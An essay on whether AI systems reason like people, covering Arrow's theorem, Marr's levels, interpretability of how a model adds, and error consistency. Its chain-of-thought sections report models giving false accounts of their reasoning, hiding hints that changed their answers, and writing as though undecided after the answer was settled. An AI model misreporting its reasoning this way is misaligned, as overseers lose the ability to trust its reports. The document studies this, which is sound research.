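Tversky meant his model to describe how people judge similarity. In it, a shared feature can make up for a distinctive one because f measures all features on a single scale, which reflects how much they stand out to the people judging. Morreau asks whether likeness in one respect can make up for unlikeness in another independently of anyone's judgment.

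### Three rankings that form a cycle

Suppose researchers rank three AI systems, X, Y and Z, by how close they come to people in three respects:

| | Closest | Second | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | X | Y | Z |
| Effort | Y | Z | X |
| Inner steps | Z | X | Y |

If we judge overall similarity by counting the respects in which one system is closer to people than another, there may be no most human-like system. Suppose researchers compare three systems, X, Y and Z, on errors, inner steps and effort. X is closer to people than Y on errors and inner steps, Y is closer than Z on errors and effort, and Z is closer than X on effort and inner steps. Whichever system the researchers call the most human-like, another is closer to people in two of the three respects.

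The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this pattern among voters in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) illustrates it with three voters who each rank three candidates differently. Morreau uses it to criticise philosophers who rely on overall similarity, particularly David Lewis. Lewis held that a person could have grown up in a travelling circus if, in some other possible world, the person who most resembles them did. In Morreau's version, Alfie, Bozo and Coco are the candidates for that person, and the comparisons between them form a cycle.

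### Arrow's conditions

Morreau argues that every other way of combining the rankings has some fault too. He adapts a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting, replacing voters with respects of similarity, and candidates with the things to be compared. Kroedel and Huber (2013), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, apply the same theorem to similarity and set out its conditions more simply. Applied to AI systems, they require the following of a rule that turns rankings in several respects into an overall ranking:

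- Ordering: the result ranks all the systems, perhaps with ties but never in a cycle.
- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Weak Pareto principle: if one system is closer to people than another in every respect, it is closer overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall comparison of two systems depends only on how those two compare in each respect, and not on where any other system comes.
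- Non-dictatorship: no single respect settles every comparison in which it favours one system, whatever the other respects show.

Arrow proved that if there are at least three systems, no rule meets all five conditions.

Counting respects breaks the ordering condition, as X, Y and Z show. The researchers could instead rank the respects by importance and use the less important ones only to break ties. If errors came first, there would be no cycle, but errors would be a dictator, because a system whose errors were slightly more human-like would be more human-like overall even if it were completely unlike a person in every other respect. Kroedel and Huber compare this to saying that Joe Bloggs is more like Caesar than Pompey was, merely because his nose is more like Caesar's.

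Another idea is to give three points for first place in each respect, two for second and one for third, but this breaks the independence condition. X, Y and Z get six points each, which seems sensible. Suppose that Z's developers then retrain it, and it drops from second place to last on effort. X moves up to second and now has seven points, while Y still has six. On this scoring, X has become more human-like overall than Y, although the two compare with each other exactly as before in every respect.

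The proof that Morreau uses shows why every rule must fail. Suppose a system W is the least human-like in every respect. By the Pareto principle, it is also the least human-like overall. Now move W to the top of the rankings in one respect after another, until it is top in every respect and so top overall. Along the way, W is never in the middle of the overall ranking. If it were, with C above it and A below it, we could rearrange the rankings so that A was ahead of C in every respect. This wouldn't change how either of them compared with W in any respect, since W is always at the very top or the very bottom. By independence, C would still be above W and W above A overall, so C would be above A. But by the Pareto principle A would be above C, a contradiction. W must therefore jump from the bottom to the top overall when it moves up in some particular respect, and the rest of the proof shows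 that this respect is a dictator.

Exact measurements alone would not help. Suppose X is 20 points closer to people than Y on a test of errors, while Y is 3 seconds closer than X on a measure of effort. Unless researchers know how many points count as much as one second, they learn no more from the sizes of these leads than from the rankings. Morreau proves that the problem remains for any scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Amartya Sen found the same about voters. Knowing how strongly each person prefers one thing to another is not enough without a way to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

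Morreau thinks that a gain in similarity in one respect usually can't exactly make up for a loss in another. With distance, this kind of compensation is possible. If a man takes a step north, away from a friend, he can get as near to the friend as before by moving a definite distance east or west. But if he puts on a little weight and so becomes less like his friend, Morreau finds it hard to believe that a change in his temperature, income or hairstyle could restore exactly the likeness he has lost.

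### Replies to Morreau

The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that Arrow's conditions are too strong for moral values. A voter might have ranked the candidates differently, but a moral value can rank a given set of options in only one way, so a rule for weighing values need not handle every combination of rankings. Similarly, X's actual errors allow only one ranking by similarity of errors. Kroedel and Huber add that some combinations are impossible when one respect depends on another. For example, if a system's errors result entirely from its inner steps, two systems with the same steps cannot differ in their errors. These points weaken the case for the unrestricted domain condition, but they don't remove the cycle among X, Y and Z, which requires only one combination of rankings. Researchers also want a rule that will work for future systems, whose rankings nobody knows yet.

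Kroedel and Huber's own solution is to score every respect on a common scale and add up the scores, giving each respect a weight. Suppose that researchers score X, Y and Z from 0 to 100 in each respect, with a higher score for being closer to people. The scores below agree with the earlier rankings:

| | Errors | Effort | Inner steps | Total, equal weights | Total, effort × 3 | Total, inner steps × 3 |
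|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 50 | 60 | 200 | 300 | 320 |
| Y | 70 | 80 | 30 | 180 | 340 | 240 |
| Z | 20 | 60 | 90 | 170 | 290 | 350 |

Ranking systems by a weighted sum can never produce a cycle, because the totals are numbers and can be put in order. No single respect determines the ranking regardless of the others, and retraining Z cannot affect the comparison between X and Y. But each of the three systems ranks first under some choice of weights.

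The encyclopedia describes another way to avoid the cycle, which is to rank things by their middle grade. This needs only grades in a shared order, such as "poor", "fair" and "good". If the researchers treat the scores in the table as grades, Y comes first with a middle grade of 70, while X and Z both have 60. Adding the scores with equal weights put X first. A common scale therefore removes the cycle, but the researchers still have to choose between rules, as well as between weights. It also requires 60 for errors to mean the same amount of likeness as 60 for inner steps, which Morreau doubts anyone can establish.

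Kroedel and Huber think Morreau has mistaken ordinary vagueness for the lack of any rate of exchange. Suppose Jones is heavier and much hotter than Smith, and then gains a kilogram. They find it natural to say that Jones would have to cool down "only a little" to be as much like Smith as before, but "vastly" if he had gained a hundred kilograms. But a larger loss of likeness needs a larger gain to make up for it whatever the rate of exchange, so the example gives little reason to prefer one rate to another.

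Their other example is more convincing. A university department is hiring a researcher on the strength of publications. It would choose a candidate with forty articles in top journals and no book over one with a book and no articles, but it would choose the candidate with the book if the other had only two articles. It is unclear whether ten articles would be enough, but the department has a rough rate of exchange between books and articles. It has one because it wants to hire a good researcher, whereas comparing Jones with Smith serves no purpose.

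A purpose can therefore supply weights that the things being compared do not. Morreau allows this in some cases. He describes a car rebuilt with some parts from the one James Dean crashed in, and says that perhaps enthusiasts can decide for themselves how many original parts would make it the same car. He objects only to letting such decisions settle questions like whether a match would have lit if someone had struck it. The question of which AI system is the most human-like seems closer to the one about the car. A teacher who wants a simulated pupil to practise on needs a system that makes a pupil's mistakes, and may not care how it produces them. A psychologist who wants a model of how people think has to give inner steps much more weight. The two could choose different systems from the table while agreeing on every score.

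### When "more human-like" has an answer

The claim that X's errors are more like a person's than Y's can be settled if the speaker says how to compare errors and the difference is large enough to detect. But one respect may include several others. X might fail on the same questions as people, while Y fails on different questions but gives the kinds of wrong answer that people give. The speaker then has to say which similarity is meant, or the problem of how to weight different respects comes back. Comparisons of inner steps are especially likely to need this detail, because people can describe the same process more or less finely.

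We can also say which of two systems is more like people overall when one is closer in every respect that counts. Suppose a fourth system, V, scores 75 for errors, 85 for effort and 40 for inner steps. It beats Y by 5, 5 and 10 points, so its total is higher on any positive weights. We don't even need the scores, because V ranks above Y in every respect. Morreau accepts such comparisons but thinks they are too rare to be much use to philosophers. His example is a man's exact double who grew up in a circus. If origins count, the double is no longer closest to the man in every respect, since many strangers have origins more like his. Similarly, V could stop being closer than Y in every respect if how a system learned also counted and V had learned from far more text than Y.

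When the respects conflict, people can agree on a ranking without agreeing on exact weights. In the table, if the other two respects count equally, X ranks above Z as long as inner steps count for less than twice as much as either of them. Anyone whose purpose keeps the weight of inner steps below that limit has a definite ranking of X and Z. If the purpose allows weights on both sides of the limit, the ranking is not definite until someone makes the purpose more precise.

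Unless a purpose is specified, the scores can't determine which of X, Y and Z is the most human-like overall. If Ana says X and Ben says Z, and they accept every number in the table, they should try stating their disagreement without the phrase "human-like". They may find that they only use the phrase with different weights in mind, in which case their dispute is verbal. But if they both want to predict which system will cope best with puzzles that people find easy, Ana may believe that human-like errors are the better guide, while Ben favors human-like steps. They would then disagree about the systems, and they could test this by giving all three the puzzles.

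## When the same answer counts as the same reasoning

A psychologist who cares most about inner steps needs to know when two systems take the same ones. She cannot tell from their answers, because different procedures can give the same answers. She also has to decide what counts as a step. Addition is a good test case because everyone agrees on the right answer and most people know more than one way to get it.

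### Marr's levels and Pylyshyn's distinction

The neuroscientist David Marr held in *Vision* (1982) that a full explanation of a system that processes information covers three levels. One of his examples was a supermarket cash register.

- The computational level is what the system computes and why. The register adds prices, and addition suits the job because, for instance, a bill should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the till.
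- The algorithmic level is how the system represents the numbers and what procedure it applies to them. A register might store decimal digits, add them from right to left and carry.
- The implementational level is the material that carries out the procedure, such as cogs, transistors or brain cells.

A child who adds on paper, one column at a time, may use the same algorithm as the register, though they are made of different materials. Two registers with the same chips may use different algorithms, one working in decimal digits and the other in binary. Someone who denies that a model reasons like a human because it runs on silicon is comparing implementations, while someone who affirms it because the answers match is comparing what the model and the human compute. Ana and Ben were disagreeing about the model's algorithm when they disagreed about whether it had adapted an old solution to the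 box puzzle.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew a related distinction in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure. A pocket calculator is weakly equivalent to a careful bookkeeper. Pylyshyn thought that a theory of how people think has to be strongly equivalent to people, and that psychologists could test this by looking at more than answers, such as how long people take. For example, a child who adds by counting upwards will need longer for 6 + 9 than for 6 + 2, and her time should grow with each unit added. A child who has memorised both sums would not be expected to show this pattern.

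### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that is only weakly equivalent to an intelligent person. Programmers write down every sensible conversation of up to an hour and store them in the machine. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. Its replies are sensible whatever the judge asks, because sensible people wrote them in advance. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence, and that any intelligence its replies show belongs to the programmers.

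Nobody could build this machine. If there were only ten sensible next words at each point in a conversation, a 100-word conversation could go in 10¹⁰⁰ ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replied that this does not matter, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were simply the ability to respond sensibly, anything with that ability would be intelligent, including a machine we can only imagine.

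That is a good reply to a philosopher who defines intelligence by behaviour, but the objection still matters when judging a real system. A language model has far too little storage to be Block's machine, but that does not show which other procedure it uses.

The objection also fails in a small domain. There are only 10,000 ways to add one number from 0 to 99 to another, and a booklet could hold all the answers. Block's machine could easily be built for two-digit addition, so correct sums alone cannot show that a system is doing anything other than looking up answers.

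### How finely to describe a procedure

Even if nobody uses a table, it is hard to say when two people add in the same way. Here are three ways to add 36 and 59:

- Add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5, carry 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.
- Add 36 and 60 to get 96, then take away 1.
- Add 30 and 50 to get 80, add 6 and 9 to get 15, then add 80 and 15.

These are all the same procedure if we describe them coarsely enough, since every competent adder takes two numbers, uses some memorised facts about smaller numbers, and combines the results. But if we describe them finely enough, even two people who both carry the 1 use different procedures. One may say "six and nine" under her breath while the other pictures the digits, and their brain cells certainly do not fire in the same order. This is called the problem of grain. Someone who can choose how finely to describe things can make "they use the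 same procedure" true or false at will.

The question is only partly verbal, because once Ana and Ben have chosen a grain, whether two adders match at that grain is a question of fact. They can find out whether each adder carries.

How finely to describe someone's reasoning depends on what one wants to predict. Suppose a teacher wants to predict her pupils' mistakes in adding 36 and 59. A pupil who forgets to carry will answer 85, and one who rounds 59 up to 60 and forgets to take away the 1 will answer 96, so she has to distinguish pupils who carry from pupils who round. She can ignore whether they mutter, unless muttering changes the mistakes. A neurologist who wants to predict which pupils would lose the ability to add after a particular brain injury may need a much finer description.

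The teacher can choose what to predict, but not which description predicts it. She might expect mistakes to depend on whether a pupil carries or rounds, then discover that tiredness predicts them far better. If Ana says that two pupils add in the same way because she only wants to predict which sums they will get right, and Ben denies it because he wants to predict which wrong answers they will give, they may agree about both pupils and disagree only about what "same way" means. If they want to predict the same thing but disagree about which description predicts it, their dispute is substantive.

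Pylyshyn hoped to define "the same procedure" without reference to anyone's purpose. He thought each mind or computer has a fixed set of basic operations, which he called its functional architecture, much as a programming language has a fixed set of commands. On his view, two systems use the same procedure if they perform the same basic operations in the same order. He proposed finding the basic operations in people by checking which processes stay the same whatever a person believes or wants. He inferred that any process altered by a change of belief is made of simpler ones.

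This standard works better for comparing people with each other than for comparing them with a language model. A network's most basic operations are multiplications and additions on long lists of numbers, and a person adding 36 and 59 does not seem to do thousands of those. On a strict reading, this difference alone would rule out strong equivalence between the model and a person on every task, without any study of how the model does them. A defender of Pylyshyn could say that the network may simulate a different set of basic operations, just as one computer can run software written for another. That is possible, but researchers would then have to decide which layer of the simulation to compare with people, which is again a choice of grain.

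### How one model adds 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, have partly traced the procedure in one case. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024. Single units in a network tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable stand-in for parts of it. Its components, called features, often respond to one recognisable property, such as a number ending in 9. They then charted which features activated which others as the model completed "36+59=". The chart shows two paths that run in parallel:

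1. One path makes an estimate. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
2. The other path deals only with the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5.
3. The network combines the two results. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The researchers also asked the model how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in school, not the one the researchers had found. They also traced the model's answer to this longer prompt and found the same two paths.

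Described broadly, the model and a schoolchild do the same thing, because both have memorised that a 6 and a 9 make a number ending in 5. In slightly more detail, the child finishes the ones before starting on the tens and carries a 1 to the tens, while the model estimates the size of the whole sum separately. This difference could matter to a teacher who wants to predict mistakes. Forgetting to carry always makes a total too low. If the model only combines the memorised last digit with its estimate, a bad estimate could make the answer ten too high as easily as ten too low, with the last digit still right.

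A method that differs from the one taught in school may still be one that people use. A shopper who sees prices of 36 and 59 may well think "a bit over 90" and notice that the total must end in 5. Saying that the model adds unlike a human requires knowing how people add two-digit numbers in their heads, which varies from person to person.

The chart describes the stand-in, so the researchers tested it by changing activity in the model itself. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in text that is not obviously about sums, such as a journal citation where the year of publication follows from the journal's founding date and the volume number. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit. This is strong evidence for that part of the account. But Lindsey and colleagues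 chose to publish their successes. They report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures a small fraction of what the model does.

Other researchers describe addition in language models differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a helix, roughly like a number line wound around a cylinder. If each turn holds ten numbers, those with the same last digit line up, and the position along the cylinder gives the size. They propose that the models add by manipulating the helices for the two numbers. According to Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, one addition module computes several remainders of the total at once. For 6 + 8, the remainder is 0 when the total is divided by 2, and 4 when it is divided by 5 or 10. The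 numbers 4, 14 and 24 all leave these remainders, so the module needs others to arrive at 14.

These may be different procedures, since the researchers did not all study the same model, or they may be the same procedure described at different levels of detail. The remainder after dividing by 10 is the last digit, so the Goodfire module, like Claude 3.5 Haiku, handles the last digit separately. Someone who only wants to predict the answers does not need the further detail of whether the module looks up a stored fact or does something like turning a dial.

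The same system can also use two methods at once. If someone tells a model to write out the addition column by column, the written lines will follow the school method, including the carried 1. But the network may still use the parallel paths to produce each line.

### What a chain of thought can show

The model described carrying the 1 after it had answered, so the description cannot have helped produce the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model takes it as input while generating the answer. It therefore seems to be better evidence of how the model produced the answer.

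Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, accept that a chain of thought helps to produce the answer but deny that it describes how the model produced it. They ask us to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard in a room where our memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval we can read the board and add one word. We would write down whatever we needed to continue, such as an intermediate result, and leave out most of the work that led to it. We might also use abbreviations that a visitor would misread. A language model is in a similar position, because it adds one token in each round and only the text carries new information into the next round.

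Their mathematical example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Suppose that a program writes these six numbers in order. It may have got the last one from all the earlier ones by the usual definition:

(1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1) = 42

But a shortcut uses only the previous number (14 × 18 ÷ 6 = 42), and a program that used it would write the same sequence. Levy and colleagues add two further possibilities. A program could compute two numbers at a time and write only every second one. Or it could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one, so the sequence on the page would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52.

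A chain of thought is more like a long answer than a recording. Its many intermediate results rule out more procedures than the final answer alone. A program that wrote 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 before 42 probably did not look up 42 in a table. But several procedures will usually still fit. The example shows only what is possible, and the paper contains no experiments. Levy and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that training on ordinary language inclines models to use words with their usual meanings, which would make the text a better guide than their argument suggests.

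### How accurate chains of thought are

Researchers studying Claude 3.5 Haiku found one chain of thought that matched the network's activity and others that did not. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, it used the square root of 64, as it wrote, and changing the answer the user suggested did not affect the result. In another problem, it had to find the cosine of 23423 and multiply it by 5, and the user mentioned having worked out the answer by hand as 4. The model cannot calculate this cosine directly, but it wrote 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5, as though it had. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the supposed cosine changed with it.

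Young (2026) ran a larger test in *Lie to Me*, giving 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same randomly chosen wrong option. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that option, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted option. Young then had another language model judge whether each chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

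Overall, the models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. They acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those about an earlier conversation. The figures also depend on how acknowledgment is judged. A second method, which began by searching for telltale phrases, put the overall rate at 82.6%, and for one model the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Young did not check either method against human judgments. The results are good evidence that models often leave out something that changed their answer, but weak evidence about exactly how often. They also concern only omissions, so a chain that mentions the hint could still misdescribe the rest of the reasoning.

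Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, asked when the answer becomes settled. They worked with two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, and compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished chain of thought:

- A probe, which is a small program trained for the purpose, read the model's internal activity.
- The researchers cut the chain short and made the model answer at once.
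- Another language model read the text and said which answer it had reached, if any.

On easier questions, which mostly tested recall, the probe could often predict the answer almost from the beginning, while the model went on writing as though it were undecided, long before the text revealed the answer. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, at least for DeepSeek-R1. For that model, the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement as the text grew differed by 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, they differed by 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind the probe even on hard questions.

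A probe can find information that the model does not yet rely on, and the text written after the probe became confident might have been a check on a first guess. When the researchers stopped the models at that point, accuracy stayed about the same, with up to 80% less text on the easier questions and 30% less on the harder ones. Any checking in that later text had mostly left the answer unchanged. Remarks such as "wait, let me reconsider" occurred almost only in responses where the probe also detected a large change, so they were not just for show.

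Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks the words in a chain of thought may matter very little. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), he compares them to mumbling to jog one's memory. His laboratory found in 2025 that replacing a model's correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones did not make it worse at a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University had earlier found that rows of dots could replace a written chain. These results show that intermediate text can help without meaning anything, but they do not show that ordinary chains are meaningless. On the hard science questions, the text and the internal activity changed together.

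Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view. Asked about the proof that settled the unit distance problem, he told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would" and that anyone can look at the chain of thought. But the version OpenAI published was a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains, so outsiders have mostly studied open models, and their findings may not hold for the strongest ones. A rewritten summary is also poor evidence that the strongest models reason in the same steps as humans.

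### What readers take from the text

Even an accurate text is useful as evidence only if people can read it correctly. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this with texts that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, had written for 15 easy arithmetic problems. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted it as depending on the deleted one. They then showed the original texts to 80 people with university degrees and asked them which one of four sentences each of 50 later sentences depended on.

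Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. None scored above 48%. On half the questions, most participants agreed on an answer, but the popular choice was right on only 40% of those questions. Participants did better on DeepSeek-R1's texts (37.8%) than on Qwen3-32B's (20.9%), where they scored below chance.

One question shows why the task was so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find the total distance. For the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters," the correct earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," not the more obvious one that gives the length. Without the correct sentence, the model next wrote about what it should find first.

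The participants misjudged what would make the model write that sentence next. But they may have understood the arithmetic, and the problem does state the length of a sprint. Deleting a remark about going step by step may change the order in which the model mentions things without changing how it solves the problem. Levy and colleagues note that they chose to work sentence by sentence and that larger or smaller units might give different results. They also did not ask participants to judge a person's written working in the same way. Readers might be poor at that too, so the low scores alone do not show that models use language in an alien way.

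### People misreport their reasons too

People often give wrong explanations of their own behaviour. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the classic evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied it. In another experiment, people who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained that it was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

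Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices. People instead explain a choice by applying a common theory of why someone would make it. Those who only heard a situation described tended to give the same reasons as those who had been in it.

The model that claimed to have carried the 1 closely resembles the shoppers, since it too gave the account that anyone would have given. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned to add by a separate process that it cannot report on. Young's models, which changed their answers because of a hint and did not mention it, also resemble the shoppers. If Ben's only reason for denying that a model reasons like a person is that it gives false accounts of itself, he will have to say the same about the shoppers. But Ana cannot use the likeness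 to show that models and people reason alike, because different processes can produce the same error.

The parallel is weaker for chains of thought. The shoppers explained a choice they had already made, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and can change it. The nearest human equivalent is thinking aloud. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people are fairly reliable when they report what they are attending to as they work, but much less reliable when they explain afterwards why they did something. People who think aloud keep a good deal in mind without saying it, while a model has only the text to carry new results from one round to the next. This gives some reason to expect the model's text to contain more of what matters.

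The experiments also differ in strength. Nisbett and Wilson could show that position influenced shoppers as a group, but not that it decided any one shopper's choice, because nobody can make a shopper forget the stockings and choose again. Young could ask the same model the same question with and without the hint. In this respect, researchers know more about why a model changed its answer than about why a person did.

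People also report their deliberate steps more accurately than the influences that Nisbett and Wilson studied. A schoolchild who says she carried the 1 usually did, and her account would help the teacher predict her mistakes, whereas the model's account of the same sum would have misled the teacher. However, an adult who simply sees that 6 and 9 make 15 is like the model in being unable to say how.

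## Whether models make the same errors and need the same effort as people

A teacher who doubts a pupil's explanation of how she adds can still study the pupil's mistakes. Suppose two pupils each get 80 sums right out of 100. They probably have the same difficulty if both miss the sums that require carrying, but probably not if one misses those and the other misses sums with a 7 in them. The teacher learns much less from their correct answers, because every sound method of addition gives the same answers, while faulty methods get different sums wrong.

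### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, built a measure on this idea and called it error consistency. They wanted to compare people with networks that recognise objects in pictures, but the measure works for any two systems that answer the same questions. It uses Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to find out how far two raters agree:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

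Observed agreement is the share of questions on which the two systems are both right or both wrong. Expected agreement is the share on which they would agree if their errors were independent, which is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) for systems with accuracies p and q. A κ of 1 means that the systems are always right and wrong together, and a κ of 0 means that they agree no more often than they would by chance.

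Suppose a model and a person each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64 questions and both wrong on 4, so expected agreement is 0.68. Here is that case beside two other possible results:

| | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 64 | 32 | 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Mostly the same mistakes | 75 | 10 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
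| Mostly different mistakes | 65 | 30 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.06 |

In the second row, for example, κ is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two systems are equally accurate, they agree as often as they would if one copied the other's result, right or wrong, on a proportion κ of the questions and answered the rest independently.

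The measure ignores which wrong answer each system gives, so two pupils who answer 85 and 96 to 36 + 59 count as agreeing. Distinguishing them requires comparing the wrong answers as well. *Human-Aligned Bench* (2025), a set of reasoning questions for models that accept both text and images, therefore records the wrong options that people commonly choose.

### Two people as the yardstick

Geirhos and colleagues describe similar errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for two systems to use the same strategy. Similar errors are not sufficient because different strategies can give the same output. They are also not always necessary, because some mistakes are random slips. Two children who both add by carrying the 1 may lose concentration on different sums, and their κ could be close to zero even though they use the same strategy.

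Researchers can allow for this by measuring how consistent people are with one another. In one of Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, people and networks had to identify objects in pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The average κ was 0.331 for two people, but only 0.068 for a person and ResNet-50, a standard network of the time. For ResNet-50 and a network modelled on the brain's visual system, it was 0.711. The two networks therefore resembled each other in their errors far more than either resembled people, or than people resembled each other.

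*The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) reports that newer vision models based on transformers agreed with people more than those older networks did, though people still agreed most with one another when they could take their time.

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tested a task closer to reasoning, comparing people with AI systems on 500 questions about collections of documents. People and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both got about 82% right, with a κ of 0.24. They also failed for different reasons. When only the people were wrong, they had usually misunderstood what they read (64% of cases). When only Gemini was wrong, it had failed to find the right passage as often as it had misunderstood one (43% each). Whether 0.24 is low depends on how consistent two people are on such questions. If two people's κ were 0.33, as it was for the pictures,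 Gemini would be nearly as consistent with a person as another person is.

Small differences in κ mean little. Klein and colleagues calculated that even with 400 questions, the 95% confidence interval around a κ of 0.5 is about 0.2 wide. When they reanalysed earlier vision experiments, the gap between people and networks remained, but many of the reported differences between networks could have arisen by chance.

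### When a model stops making mistakes

Suppose a model answers every question correctly, and a person answers a proportion p correctly. They agree exactly when the person is right, so observed agreement is p. Expected agreement is (p × 1) + ((1 − p) × 0), which is also p. Because the two are equal, κ is 0 for any person who makes mistakes. If the person also makes no mistakes, the formula divides zero by zero and κ is undefined.

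Geirhos and colleagues interpret a κ of zero as a sign of independent strategies, and they advise against using the measure when accuracy is perfect. A flawless model would have a κ of zero whether it used the person's method without her mistakes or a method no person has ever used.

This problem also affects models that are less than perfect. If a model gets 98 questions out of 100 right and a person gets 80, they agree most when the model's two mistakes are among the person's twenty. Observed agreement is then 0.82, expected agreement is 0.788, and κ is only 0.15, although the person also missed every question the model missed. As models improve, their κ must eventually fall, and a reader could easily take this to mean that they work less like people than before.

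Klein and colleagues recommend choosing questions that people get right half the time, because κ then equals the proportion of human results that a model copies, whatever the model's accuracy. This makes scores easier to compare across models. But a model that gets nearly everything right copies hardly any human mistakes, so it still scores close to zero.

On word puzzles, a strong model can avoid many of the mistakes that people and weaker models share. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles and collected three human judgments of each. Most models did better on the puzzles that people found easier. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 46.8% of the puzzles that all three human judgments got right, but only 17.8% of those that all three got wrong. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three got wrong. The researchers examined these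 puzzles and found no single explanation; the model just seemed better at coming up with candidate answers and choosing between them.

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023) found a similar pattern in older models from OpenAI. As the models became more complex, they began to make the same intuitive mistakes as people, but these mistakes then disappeared in ChatGPT.

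A model that can now answer a question easily could still predict that people will find it hard. Current models are not very good at this. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) had models estimate how difficult exam questions are for students. The rank correlation with real difficulty was 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the models agreed with each other more than with the students' results. This test measures how well a model judges difficulty for people, which is a separate question from whether it makes the same errors as they do.

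### Errors that depend on the subject

The man who concluded that roses are flowers made a typically human mistake, because his premises did not prove it. Psychologists call this a content effect, meaning that the subject of a problem affects how well people reason about it, even when the logic stays the same.

Peter Wason's selection task is the standard example. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. People must say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other." The answer is A and 7, but most people choose A and 4, or only A. When the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16, most people correctly choose beer and 16.

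Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested language models on this task and other logical problems, and gave the result in their title, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024). The models they tested are now obsolete, but *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey of later work by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), still lists content effects among the biases that models share with people. They attribute such biases partly to training text, because people's reasoning errors leave patterns in what they write. A model could learn a mistake from this text without having the weakness that causes it in people.

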